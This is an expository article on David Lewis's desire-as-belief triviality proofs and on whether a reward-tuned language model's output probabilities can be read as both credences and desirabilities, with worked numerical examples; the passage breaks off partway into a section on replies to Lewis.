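# Desire-as-belief triviality results and the reading of tuned language-model probabilities as credences about goodness

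## Credence, desirability and tuned language models

The desire-as-belief thesis holds that a rational person desires something exactly to the degree that she believes it to be good. The philosopher David Lewis argued in two papers, published in 1988 and 1996, that the thesis conflicts with standard decision theory, the mathematical account of how a rational person's beliefs, desires and choices are related. Philosophers call his proofs triviality results, which are proofs that a thesis can hold only in degenerate cases, such as a person who is certain of everything or indifferent to everything. Some philosophers have since rejected Lewis's premises, and others have looked for a version of the thesis that his proofs don't rule out.

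A language model assigns probabilities to texts. Its developers first train it to predict text, then usually tune it on a reward, a score for how good an output is, which shifts probability toward high-scoring outputs. Suppose someone asks a tuned model whether to accept a job offer, and the model assigns probability 0.6 to "Yes". That number might be a degree of belief that "Yes" comes next, or that "Yes" is a good answer. It might instead be the strength of a preference for "Yes", or both a belief and a preference. Lewis's proofs seem to have some bearing on this last reading, but applying them requires extra premises about what the 0.6 stands for.

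### Degrees of belief

Decision theorists treat belief as a matter of degree and take propositions as its objects. In this literature, a proposition is a set of possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of the proposition that it rains at a particular time, which is the set of all worlds where it rains then and is true if the actual world is one of them. For a language model, complete outputs can serve as worlds, so the proposition that the answer begins with "Yes" is the set of all outputs whose first word is "Yes".

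A credence is a degree of belief, represented by a probability $P$ that ranges from 0, for certainty that the proposition is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must be the sum of their credences.

Take a schoolteacher on a winter evening who thinks that tomorrow could go in three ways. (The values in the last column come into play a little later.)

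| World | Her credence | Its value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, school closed | 0.15 | 10 |
| Snow, school open | 0.05 | 2 |
| Dry, school open | 0.80 | 4 |

Her credence in snow is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. The conditional probability of $B$ given $A$ is the share of $A$'s probability that falls inside $B$:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}.$$

So her probability that the school closes, given snow, is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75.

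Conditionalization is the standard Bayesian rule for learning. Someone who becomes certain of $A$, and learns nothing more, should set her new credence in every proposition $B$ to her old $P(B \mid A)$. If the teacher sees snow, her credence that the school is closed should go from 0.15 to 0.75. Richard Jeffrey, the American philosopher whose decision theory Lewis used, extended the rule to evidence that doesn't make someone certain. If a late forecast only raises the teacher's credence in snow to 0.6, her credence that the school is closed becomes 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.45. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that Lewis's first proof uses Jeffrey's extended rule, while his later, simpler proof needs only ordinary conditionalization.

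A language model that writes word by word uses conditional probabilities throughout. Once it has written "Yes", the probabilities of the possible continuations are the probabilities of complete outputs, conditional on the output beginning with "Yes".

### Desirability as news value

Jeffrey's theory uses the same objects for belief and desire. The teacher can have a credence in snow, and she can also find snow more or less desirable. An act is a proposition too, one that she happens to be able to make true. Write $u(w)$ for the value she places on a world $w$. The desirability of a proposition $A$ is then

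$$V(A) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid A)\, u(w),$$

the average value of the worlds in $A$, weighted by their probability given $A$. For snow this comes to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. Only one dry world is on her list, so the desirability of a dry day is its value, 4.

$V$ is usually interpreted as "news value", meaning that $V(A)$ measures how welcome the news that $A$ would be. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) credits this interpretation to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it to Jeffrey. It fits the example well, because the teacher would be much happier to hear that snow is coming than that it isn't. She cannot make it snow, so $V$ does not guide her actions here.

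Desirability differs from likelihood. The teacher thinks snow unlikely (0.20) but finds it very desirable (8), and both numbers come from the same table. Desirability can also differ from what she has reason to do, because welcome news is sometimes only a symptom of something good, and bringing about the symptom doesn't bring about the good thing. Lewis thought that choices should depend on what an act causes, and he rejected Jeffrey's formula as a guide to action. As Hájek and Pettit explain, he still accepted it as a measure of how desirable a state of affairs is, and the desire-as-belief thesis is about desirability in that sense.

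Jeffrey's theory treats a proposition's desirability as an average over the ways it could come true, so a proposition can't be better than all of them or worse than all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a preference axiom to this effect as the theory's distinguishing rationality condition.

Because the formula uses conditional probabilities, plain factual beliefs can also change what someone desires. Suppose the head teacher announces that the school will open whatever the weather. When the teacher conditionalizes on this, the probability of the first world falls to zero and the desirability of snow falls from 8 to 2. Snow was good news and is now bad news, although she values each world as she did before. Everyone in the debate accepts that factual beliefs can affect desires in this way, but they disagree about beliefs about goodness itself.

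The scale of $V$ is partly a convention, which matters when comparing $V$ with a probability. The teacher's values run from 2 to 10, but dividing them all by ten doesn't change her preferences, and it gives snow a desirability of 0.8. Any desirabilities with an upper and a lower limit can be rescaled to fit between 0 and 1. Hájek and Pettit note that the desire-as-belief thesis needs this step, since a desirability of 8 could not equal any credence. After rescaling, it makes sense to ask whether 0.8 is also the teacher's credence in something. The natural candidate is her credence that snow would be good, not her credence in snow, which is 0.20.

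### Humeans and anti-Humeans

*Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, a reprint of the 1988 paper) begins with a philosophy department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. Lewis's opponent thinks this shows that a belief about goodness can move you against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and some are cold. The thought of having Neiss down the corridor gives you pleasure. Your desire to hire the best philosopher comes with no such feeling, but it is still a desire and can move you.

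Lewis defends what philosophers call a Humean view, after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hájek and Pettit put the view in terms of what rationality demands: no belief by itself rationally requires a corresponding desire, and no desire rationally requires a corresponding belief. On this view a person could be certain that giving to charity is good, have no wish at all that she or anyone else should give, and still be perfectly rational. An anti-Humean denies this. One kind of anti-Humean holds that a belief, to some degree, that a thing is good rationally requires a desire for it to a matching degree. The desire-as-belief thesis is an exact version of that demand. It equates the desirability of $A$ with the credence in a goodness proposition, Å, the proposition that $A$ is good. (Lewis calls it "A-halo", because of the ring.)

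Jeffrey's theory by itself is compatible with the Humean view. The formula for $V$ combines credences with the values $u(w)$, but it does not restrict which values may go with which credences. Two teachers could agree in every credence, including the credence that snow would be good, yet place quite different values on the worlds where it snows, and both would satisfy the formula. An anti-Humean wants to add a rule under which at least one of them is irrational, and Lewis's proofs are about whether a rule of that kind is consistent with the rest of the theory.

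There is some dispute about whether the desire-as-belief thesis is anti-Humean. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* cites Michael Smith, a defender of the Humean theory of motivation, who allows that rationality may require certain beliefs and desires to occur together. A Humean of Smith's kind holds only that beliefs and desires are distinct states that can exist without each other, so he could accept the thesis as a rule for rational people. If Lewis's proofs are sound, rational people cannot obey this rule, whether or not it is compatible with Humeanism.

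### What tuning does to a distribution

The base distribution $p_0$ is the model's distribution over outputs just before its developers tune it on a reward. It gives each complete output $y$ a probability $p_0(y)$. Each prompt has its own distribution, but considering one prompt at a time is enough here.

The reward $r(y)$ is a number assigned to each output $y$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to obtain it. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices, commonly assuming that the odds of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ are $\exp(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$. The comparisons therefore determine differences in reward but not its absolute level. For mathematics or code, an automatic checker can replace the human judges. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement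 Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies that setting, where a correct output scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0.

The distribution with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, so adjusting the model to maximize average reward would push it towards producing only that output. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even with a flawless reward, because giving any probability to a second-best output lowers the average, however good that output is.

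Developers commonly prevent this by charging the model for moving away from $p_0$. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

It is zero when $q$ and $p_0$ are the same distribution and positive otherwise. Tuning then looks for the distribution $q$ with the highest value of

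$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0),$$

where the positive number $\beta$ sets the price of divergence. Exactly one distribution comes out best:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, \exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\, \exp(r(y)/\beta).$$

The proof takes a few lines. Rearranging the formula for $\pi$ gives $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi(y)/p_0(y)) + \beta \log Z$. Put this in place of $r(y)$ in $J(q)$, and the terms in $p_0$ cancel, which leaves

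$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi).$$

The first term does not depend on $q$, and the second subtracts a positive amount unless $q = \pi$. So $\pi$ is the unique maximizer, with a score of $\beta \log Z$.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, finds the formula in work on control theory from 2005 and 2007 and says that the language-model literature largely rediscovered it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for the whole trajectory of an agent that acts over many steps.

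Real tuning only approaches the ideal $\pi$. A network may be unable to represent $\pi$ exactly, and Dymetman argues that when it can't, a low $\beta$ in the binary setting tends to push the network toward a handful of correct outputs. Some recent training methods leave out the penalty, so the formula doesn't describe even their target. But the method that produced the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 includes the penalty.

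### Three outputs

To illustrate the formula, suppose a model has three possible outputs, with base probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and weights $\exp(r/\beta)$ of 1, 2 and 4.

| Output | $p_0$ | Weight $\exp(r/\beta)$ | $p_0$ × weight | $\pi$ | $\pi / p_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.263 | 0.526 |
| Second | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.316 | 1.053 |
| Third | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.421 | 2.105 |

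The products in the fourth column sum to $Z$ = 1.9, and dividing each by 1.9 gives $\pi$. Tuning has reversed the order, so the first output, which was the most probable in the base distribution, is now the least probable.

$Z$ makes the tuned probabilities sum to 1. It is also the average weight under the base distribution, so tuning raises the probability of outputs with a weight above 1.9 and lowers the probability of those below it. The second output, with a weight of 2, barely gains. Because $Z$ is the same for every output, it cancels when outputs are compared, and the numbers in the last column are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, just like the weights. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies all the weights and $Z$ by the same factor, which leaves $\pi$ unchanged, so the tuned distribution depends on the rewards only through their differences.

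The parameter $\beta$ determines how much a given difference in reward can change the probabilities. If the rewards in the example stay the same and $\beta$ is halved, the weights become 1, 4 and 16, and the tuned probabilities become 0.102, 0.245 and 0.653. If $\beta$ is doubled instead, the probabilities are 0.378, 0.320 and 0.302, and the first output is again the most probable. As $\beta$ grows without limit, $\pi$ approaches $p_0$, and as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, all the probability goes to the output with the highest reward.

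The penalty also discourages collapse onto a single output. With $\beta$ = 1, the rewards are the logarithms of the weights: 0, 0.693 and 1.386. The base distribution has an average reward of 0.485 and no penalty, so it scores 0.485. A distribution that always gives the third output has a reward of 1.386 but a penalty of 1.609, so it scores −0.223, which is worse than no tuning. The tuned distribution in the table scores 0.642.

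When the reward only marks outputs as correct or incorrect, several outputs can tie for best. Dymetman shows that, as $\beta$ goes to zero, the tuned distribution then approaches the base distribution conditional on the output being correct. The teacher uses the same rule on learning that it has snowed. If a checker rejects the first output and accepts the second and third, the three probabilities approach 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The second and third outputs have different probabilities despite getting the same score because their base probabilities were in the ratio three to two.

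### Three ways to read the number

The limiting case suggests that tuning is a kind of learning, and Korbak and colleagues argue for this view in general. They treat $p_0$ as the prior (the credences held before the evidence comes in), $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ as the evidence, and $\pi$ as the posterior (the credences that result). $\pi$ then looks like belief, but it also looks like preference, because the "evidence" consists of scores for how good the outputs are. Rafailov and colleagues write that the tuned network represents "both the language model and the (implicit) reward", where the implicit reward is, up to a constant, $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi/p_0$.

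Anyone who says that the tuned probability is both a belief and a preference must specify what the belief is about and which number measures the preference. On the occurrence reading, the tuned probability of $y$ is both the credence that $y$ occurs and the desirability of $y$, so the third output has a credence and a desirability of 0.421. On the goodness reading, the tuned probability of $y$ is the credence that $y$ is good, and this credence is the desirability of $y$, so 0.421 is the credence that the third output is good. On the ratio reading, desirability comes from the tuned probability divided by the base probability, which is 2.105 for the third output, and the tuned probability alone does not measure it.

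## Lewis's proof that desire is not belief about goodness

The view Lewis argues against resembles the goodness reading, on which one number is both a credence about goodness and a desirability. *Desire as belief II* (Lewis 1999), a reprint of his 1996 paper, starts from Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions. Lewis takes "reason" to mean the faculty that regulates belief and "passion" to mean desire of every kind, including calm desires. Belief and desire both come in degrees, so he restates the remark as the decision-theoretic claim that our actions serve our values according to our credences. His opponent thinks that some of those values are themselves credences.

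Lewis's opponent could say that some desires are necessarily connected to beliefs, that some beliefs function as desires, or that one state is both a belief and a desire. Hájek and Pettit quote Lewis as saying that he takes these descriptions to be equivalent.

### The exact thesis

Lewis's 1996 formulation goes as follows. There is a function that assigns to each proposition $A$ a goodness proposition Å such that, necessarily, for every credence function $P$,

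$$V(A) = P(\text{Å}).$$

Lewis's thesis introduces the function before the credence functions, so Å has to stay the same however the person's credences change. The thesis is like saying that one key opens every door, rather than that every door has a key.

If Å could be a different proposition for each credence function, the thesis would be almost empty, because it would be true of anyone who had, for each desirability, some credence of the same size. In the winter example, snow has a desirability of 0.8 for the schoolteacher, on a scale from 0 to 1, and her credence that tomorrow will be dry also happens to be 0.8. Nobody would conclude that "tomorrow will be dry" is the proposition that snow would be good. Lewis thought an anti-Humean should take no comfort from such matches, although some of his critics have tried to build a serious theory on a goodness proposition that varies with the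 person's state of mind.

The scale must also stay fixed. Desirabilities can be rescaled, so the equality may hold on one scale and fail on another, as Hájek and Pettit note. The thesis is best understood as the claim that the equality holds on one suitable scale and continues to hold on that scale as the agent learns.

Lewis allows that $V(A)$ and $P(\text{Å})$ can be equal at a particular moment, and both of his proofs begin with a person for whom they are. He then finds evidence that she could rationally respond to, and shows that the two numbers are no longer equal once she does.

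### The 1988 proof

Hájek and Pettit outline the earlier proof. When uncertain evidence shifts the person's credences by Jeffrey's extended rule, her new credence in Å is a linear function of the shift. The new desirability of $A$ is one linear function of the shift divided by another, so the two cannot stay equal except in trivial cases.

The algebra is short if the evidence bears on a single yes-or-no question $E$. Let $x$ be her new credence in $E$. Jeffrey's rule leaves the probabilities conditional on each answer alone, so her new credence in Å is

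$$P_x(\text{Å}) = x\,P(\text{Å} \mid E) + (1-x)\,P(\text{Å} \mid \text{not-}E),$$

which is a straight line in $x$. Now write $a$ and $b$ for the probability of $A$ given $E$ and given not-$E$, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the desirability of "$A$ and $E$" and of "$A$ and not-$E$". The new desirability of $A$ is

$$V_x(A) = \frac{x\,a\,v_1 + (1-x)\,b\,v_2}{x\,a + (1-x)\,b}.$$

The denominator is her new credence in $A$. It appears because desirability is an average over only the worlds in $A$, and it usually turns the line into a curve.

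Let $A$ be snow and let $E$ be the school's closing. Dividing the teacher's values by ten gives 1 for snow with the school closed and 0.2 for snow with the school open. In her worlds the school closes only when it snows, so $a = 1$. If the school opens, the probability of snow is 0.05 / 0.85, so $b = 1/17$. The formula for $V_x(A)$ gives the middle column below.

| Credence that the school closes | Desirability of snow | Credence in Å, if the thesis holds in the top and bottom rows |
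|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 (her actual credence) | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the thesis holds both when she is certain that the school will open and when she is certain that it will close, her credence in Å is 0.20 in the first case and 1 in the second. In between, her credence in Å must lie on the straight line that joins those two points, so it is 0.32 in her actual state, where the desirability of snow is 0.80. (The argument doesn't require complete certainty, because no three points on the desirability curve lie on one line.) The result is the same whichever proposition Å is, since the calculation assumes only that Å stays the same throughout.

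The mismatch comes from the weights. Her credence in Å today is an average of the credences she would have after each answer, weighted by the answers' probabilities, 0.15 and 0.85. The desirability of snow today is also an average of the desirabilities it would have after each answer, but weighted by the answers' probabilities *given snow*, 0.75 and 0.25. Snow makes it much more likely that the school closes, so the two averages differ.

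They agree only if snow is equally probable whether or not the school closes, equally desirable either way, or possible in only one of those two cases. To escape the proof altogether, a person would have to meet one of these conditions for every proposition $A$ and every question on which she might get evidence.

### The 1996 proof

Lewis later called his first proof "needlessly complicated" and gave a simpler one. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, calls it the updating argument. It uses a premise known as Invariance, according to which learning that $A$ is true does not change the desirability of $A$. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, sets out the steps in roughly this way:

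1. Before she learns anything, the thesis gives $V(A) = P(\text{Å})$.
2. Suppose she learns $A$ and nothing else. By conditionalization, her new credence in Å is $P(\text{Å} \mid A)$. The thesis is supposed to hold in her new state too, so with $V_A$ for her new desirabilities, $V_A(A) = P(\text{Å} \mid A)$.
3. By Invariance, $V_A(A) = V(A)$.
4. Putting these together, $P(\text{Å} \mid A) = P(\text{Å})$. In other words, $A$ and Å are probabilistically independent, and learning that $A$ is true would not affect her credence that $A$ is good.
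5. Suppose that she instead learns "$A$ or Å". Her credence in Å rises, because Å is false in every world that she has just ruled out. Her probability for Å given $A$ stays the same, because she has not ruled out any world in $A$. If the two were equal before, they are now unequal.

But steps 1 to 4 also apply to her new state. If the thesis and Invariance still held, $A$ and Å would be independent in that state, and step 5 shows that they aren't.

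Independence is a strange requirement. If your department usually hires well, the news that it hired Meane should make you more confident that hiring him was good. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, note that many probability functions violate independence from the start. Step 5 shows that even a person whose credences satisfy independence will violate it if she learns the right thing.

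### Four cells of one quarter

Let $A$ be the proposition that Meane gets the job, and Å the proposition that his getting it would be good. You have no idea about either, and neither bears on the other, so you give a credence of 0.25 to each of the four combinations. You then ask someone who knows all the facts, including the facts about goodness, whether at least one of $A$ and Å is true. She answers only "yes".

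| Combination | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and that is good | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and that is not good | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get it, though it would have been good | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get it, and it would not have been good | 0.25 | 0 |

Your credence in Å has risen from 0.25 + 0.25 = 1/2 to 2/3. Your credence in Å given $A$ was 0.25 / 0.50 = 1/2 and has not changed.

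Suppose you value the worlds in the first row at 1 and those in the second row at 0. Then $V(A)$, the desirability of $A$, was initially 1/2, as the thesis requires. It is still 1/2, because the two rows in which Meane gets the job remain equally probable. But your credence that the appointment would be good is now 2/3.

If Meane got the job, you would have heard "yes" whether or not that was good, so in that case you learn nothing about Å from the answer. If he didn't get it, you learn that it would have been good. All of the increase in your credence in Å therefore comes from worlds where Meane doesn't get the job, and Jeffrey's formula for the desirability of his getting it leaves out those worlds.

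The example also shows that one piece of evidence is enough to make $V(A)$ and $P(\text{Å})$ differ. Once the value of each world is fixed, the argument does not need independence, because the evidence changes $P(\text{Å})$ but not $V(A)$.

Other evidence breaks the equality too. Bradley and List use the proposition that $A$ and Å are not both true. Learning this removes the first row of the four cells and leaves 1/3 in each of the others. Your credence in Å falls to 1/3, and the desirability of $A$ falls to 0, since the only remaining way for Meane to get the job isn't good. If you learn "$A$ or not-Å" instead, your credence in Å also falls to 1/3 but the desirability of $A$ stays at 1/2, so it ends up above the credence rather than below it.

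### The premises

Apart from the thesis itself, and conditionalization as the way to respond to certain evidence, the 1996 proof rests on five assumptions.

1. Å is the same proposition before and after the person learns something.
2. Each fully specific world keeps its value $u(w)$ when she learns something.
3. She may conditionalize on any proposition to which she gives a positive credence, including "$A$ or Å".
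4. Desirability is Jeffrey's $V$.
5. Her credences are not extreme, so that all four combinations of $A$ and Å have some probability.

Hájek and Pettit take Lewis's assumption about Å to mean that everyone shares one goodness proposition for each $A$. Campbell takes it to allow different rational people to have different ones, since otherwise two people with the same credences would have to have the same desires. The proof works on either reading because it is about one person's change from an earlier state to a later one, and it only requires that *her* Å stays the same.

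The assumption about values restricts which changes of mind the proof considers. *Supposition and Choice* distinguishes a doxastic change in expected value, caused by a change in the person's probabilities, from a valuational change, caused by a change in the underlying values. People sometimes come to care about different things, and Lewis need not deny this. He claims that a purely doxastic change, one that comes just from learning, is enough to make desirability differ from credence in goodness.

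Williams notes that someone can accept that all learning goes by conditionalization without accepting that every proposition is one a person could learn by itself. Lewis's 1996 argument needs this stronger claim, and Williams thinks this is the natural place to resist the argument. The proposition "$A$ or Å" mixes fact and value in an odd way, and perhaps nobody ever gets exactly that as evidence.

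In Lewis's defense, the thesis failed for the schoolteacher even though she only needed to be able to find out something ordinary, whether a school was open. Lewis had also faced a very similar complaint in an earlier debate. Some philosophers held that the probability of "if $A$, then $B$" always equals the probability of $B$ given $A$, and Lewis proved that this too holds only in trivial cases. His proof assumed that a person could conditionalize on a wide range of propositions. In *Probabilities of Conditionals II* he showed that the result holds even if she can conditionalize only on the members of one finite partition, that is, on each of a finite list of mutually exclusive answers to one question, such as "closed" and "open".

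The two debates are closely connected. In the hiring example, the desirability of $A$ is the probability of a good outcome given $A$, because you value good outcomes at 1 and the rest at 0. The thesis then requires a fixed proposition whose credence always equals that conditional probability. Campbell rejects the updating argument but agrees that Lewis could use his results on conditionals to argue that no such proposition exists. Campbell adds that this would be a different argument and that those results are controversial.

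The corresponding assumption in the 1988 proof, as Byrne and Hájek describe it in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, is that Jeffrey's rule is a rationally *permissible* way to change one's mind. This is weaker than assuming that rational people must always use it. The thesis is supposed to hold for every rational credence function, so one permissible change of mind that breaks the equality is enough to refute it.

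The assumption about extreme credences is the easiest to grant. If $A$ and Å are independent and the person is unsure about both, all four combinations have positive probability. Someone could save the thesis by denying that rational people ever give all four positive probability, but then the thesis would apply only to people who have ruled out one of the combinations. Williams thinks an anti-Humean who accepts that restriction has already lost the argument.

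Given these assumptions, a defender of the thesis has to say that rational people don't always update in the Bayesian way. Campbell reports that Lewis thought it was clear we should give up the thesis and keep Bayesian updating. Bayesian updating has a lot of support that has nothing to do with desire, and an anti-Humean can look for another way to make her idea precise.

### Pain as the sole good

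Step 3 of the 1996 proof, Invariance, follows from two of the listed assumptions, namely Jeffrey's formula and fixed values for worlds. If $P_A$ is the person's credence function after learning $A$, then

$$V_A(A) = \sum_w P_A(w \mid A)\,u(w) = \sum_w P(w \mid A)\,u(w) = V(A).$$

The middle equality holds because conditionalizing on $A$ a second time changes nothing. Williams gives this derivation, and so does the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz in a blog post. Nor is Invariance a peculiarity of Lewis's. *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* observes that Jeffrey and James Joyce, another influential decision theorist, both accept a thesis that implies it. (Several philosophers reject Invariance all the same, partly because something you already know is no longer news.)

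The derivation depends on the values of worlds staying fixed when beliefs change. An anti-Humean has an obvious reason to doubt this, since she ties desires to beliefs about goodness. Suppose she hears that Meane has been appointed and thinks better of the appointment because she trusts the department. It seems she should now place a higher value on the worlds where Meane gets the job. If so, the value of a world depends on her beliefs, and Invariance is false.

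Lewis answered this in 1988, in a passage that *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* quotes at length. He first notes that if Invariance holds for every fully specific case in which $A$ is true, it holds for $A$. Learning $A$ does not alter the relative weights of those cases, so their average value can change only if the value of some case changes. The remaining question is whether a change in belief could change the value of a fully specific case.

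Lewis agrees that how much you value a case could change with your opinions about goodness if the case is specific only about ordinary facts. For example, a complete description of the next ten years in the department might include every lecture, paper and quarrel but leave out which of these things are good. How much you value that case will depend on your opinions about goodness, so it should change when they do. But a possible world, as Lewis understands it, is specific in *all* relevant respects, so it includes a complete hypothesis about what would be good. You can evaluate the world by that hypothesis without consulting your own opinion.

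Lewis illustrates this by asking how good it would be if pain were the sole good and we were all about to be in excruciating, everlasting pain. He says he has to answer that it would be good, and so he values the case highly. He is convinced that pain is not good, but this conviction makes his credence in the case negligible rather than lowering the value he assigns to it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this fits with ordinary desires. Take two worlds in which everyone suffers forever. Pain is good in the first world, which has value 1, and bad in the second, which has value 0. If you think the second world is a million times more probable than the first, the desirability of everlasting pain is about 0.000001, so you don't want it. Now suppose a philosopher persuades you that pain is almost certainly good. The desirability of everlasting pain rises to nearly 1, although the value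 of each world stays the same. Beliefs about goodness can therefore greatly change desires, as the anti-Humean wanted, but they do so entirely by changing the probabilities of the worlds.

The same treatment applies to Meane. If news of his appointment makes you think better of it, your credence moves toward the worlds in which the appointment is good. You don't also need to revise the value of those worlds, and raising it would count the same change of opinion twice.

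*Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, which later rejects Invariance, separates two claims in Lewis's defence. The first is that a fully specific case settles, for every proposition, whether that proposition is good. The second is that what the case settles determines how much a rational person values the case. Lewis thought that an anti-Humean should accept both claims, which makes his argument strong against her in particular. She can hardly say that rational people's desires follow their beliefs about goodness and also that, on the supposition that pain is the sole good, a rational person might place no value on pain.

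A Humean could value the painful world at zero under every hypothesis about goodness, because he takes preferences among complete worlds to be basic. But then he has no reason to expect those preferences to change when he learns a fact. The proof needs the values to stay the same while the person learns, but they don't have to agree with the hypotheses about goodness.

Lewis's 1988 proof uses a slightly weaker premise than his 1996 proof. According to *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, he first assumed Invariance only for maximally specific propositions and later extended it to all propositions. Anyone who accepts the averaging argument above will accept the extension too.

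### How far the result extends

So far goodness has been all or nothing, which is clearly a simplification. Suppose instead that there are several levels of goodness, and let Å$_i$ be the proposition that $A$ is good to degree $i$. The natural revision of the thesis equates the desirability of $A$ with the expected level:

$$V(A) = \sum_i i\,P(\text{Å}_i).$$

Williams reports that Lewis's 1988 paper also covers this case. To adapt the four-cell example, let the levels be 0, 1/2 and 1, let $A$ have a probability of 1/2, and let all six combinations be equally probable. The expected level is 1/2, and so is the desirability of $A$, if you value each world in $A$ at the level that holds there. Suppose you then learn that either $A$ is true or $A$ is good to degree 1. This leaves three combinations in which $A$ is true and one in which it is false, each with a probability of 1/4. The expected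 level rises to (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.625, while the desirability of $A$ stays at 0.5. Adding more levels wouldn't help, because the levels of goodness in worlds where $A$ is false would still affect the expected level but not $V(A)$.

Hájek and Pettit argue that it doesn't help to weaken the equality so that a rational person's desires only roughly match her beliefs about goodness, or are only proportional to them, because the gap can be large and can open in either direction. Suppose that $A$ has a probability of 0.1, and that Å is independent of it with a probability of 0.5. Learning "$A$ or Å" raises the credence in Å to 0.91, while learning "$A$ or not-Å" instead lowers it to 0.09. The desirability of $A$ is 0.5 in both cases, which is a little over half the first credence and more than five times the second. The less likely $A$ is, the wider the gap becomes.

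In 1988 John Collins argued against a qualitative version of the thesis, one that does not use numbers. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* summarises his result, which is that this version is inconsistent with plausible constraints on how a person should revise her beliefs. The conflict therefore does not arise only from measuring belief and desire on the same scale from 0 to 1. Hájek and Pettit observe that all of these negative results, including Lewis's and Collins's, keep Å fixed while the person's beliefs change.

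The proofs also don't depend on what "good" means. Å could be the proposition that $A$ is objectively good, or that $A$ would satisfy the person's own considered desires. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* points out that many subjectivists about value, who deny that goodness is independent of what people want, want to say that a rational person desires things to the degree that she expects them to satisfy her. If Lewis is right, they can't say so in this form.

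This generality affects how much we can learn about ethics from the result. Hájek and Pettit quote the philosopher Graham Oddie, who argues that the 1988 result is unsound but thinks that, if it were sound, it would come as close as any argument could to refuting realism about value. A realist might hope that a perfectly rational person's desires would be in complete harmony with her beliefs about the good, and Oddie's worry is that Lewis's proof seems to make this impossible. Hájek and Pettit accept the proof but not the conclusion about realism, because a problem that arises just as much for subjectivists is not a good reason to prefer subjectivism.

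In *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995), Horacio Arló-Costa, John Collins and Isaac Levi show that the thesis can hold only for someone who is certain about everything or indifferent to everything. Their argument relies on Invariance, as Lewis's does.

A few more steps from Lewis's 1996 proof lead to a similar conclusion. If the thesis remains true of a person whatever she learns, then learning "$A$ or Å" must leave her credence in Å unchanged. Unless that credence is already 0 or 1, this requires her to be certain of "$A$ or Å" already. Since $A$ and Å are independent for her, she must then be certain of $A$. So whenever she is unsure whether $A$ is true, the desirability of $A$ must be exactly 0 or 1.

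If she considers at least three worlds possible, she must value any two of them equally. For each of the two, she is unsure whether it is the actual world, so she values it at 0 or 1. Since she considers a third world possible, she is also unsure whether the actual world is one of the two, so the proposition that it is must also have a desirability of 0 or 1. But that desirability is an average of the two worlds' values, and if one were 0 and the other 1, the average would fall strictly between them. She therefore values all the worlds she considers possible equally, and no news could be good or bad for her. If she considers only two worlds possible, she can still prefer one to the other, but then she has only one yes-or-no question left to settle about the whole world.

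## Replies that reject Lewis's premises about learning

Lewis's 1996 proof depends on what happens when a person learns $A$ and when she learns "$A$ or Å". Some philosophers think he got the first case wrong, because we stop desiring things once we know we have them. Others doubt that anyone ever learns a proposition like "$A$ or Å" and nothing else. Either objection would block the proof, but desire-as-belief could still be false, since another argument might reach Lewis's conclusion without the disputed premise.

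### Old news

Orri Stefánsson argues in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* that Invariance is inconsistent with Jeffrey's decision theory. He and Richard Bradley make the case again in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*. They start from the tautology $T$, the proposition that is true in every world. For any proposition $B$, Jeffrey's formula gives

$$V(T) = P(B)\,V(B) + P(\text{not-}B)\,V(\text{not-}B).$$

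Jeffrey set $V(T)$ to zero, whatever the person believes. That suits a measure of news value, because nobody is glad or sorry to hear that it will either snow or not snow. As $B$ becomes more probable, the second term shrinks toward zero, so $V(B)$ approaches $V(T)$ and equals it once the person is certain of $B$. If $B$ was good or bad news beforehand, learning it has changed its desirability, so Invariance is false.

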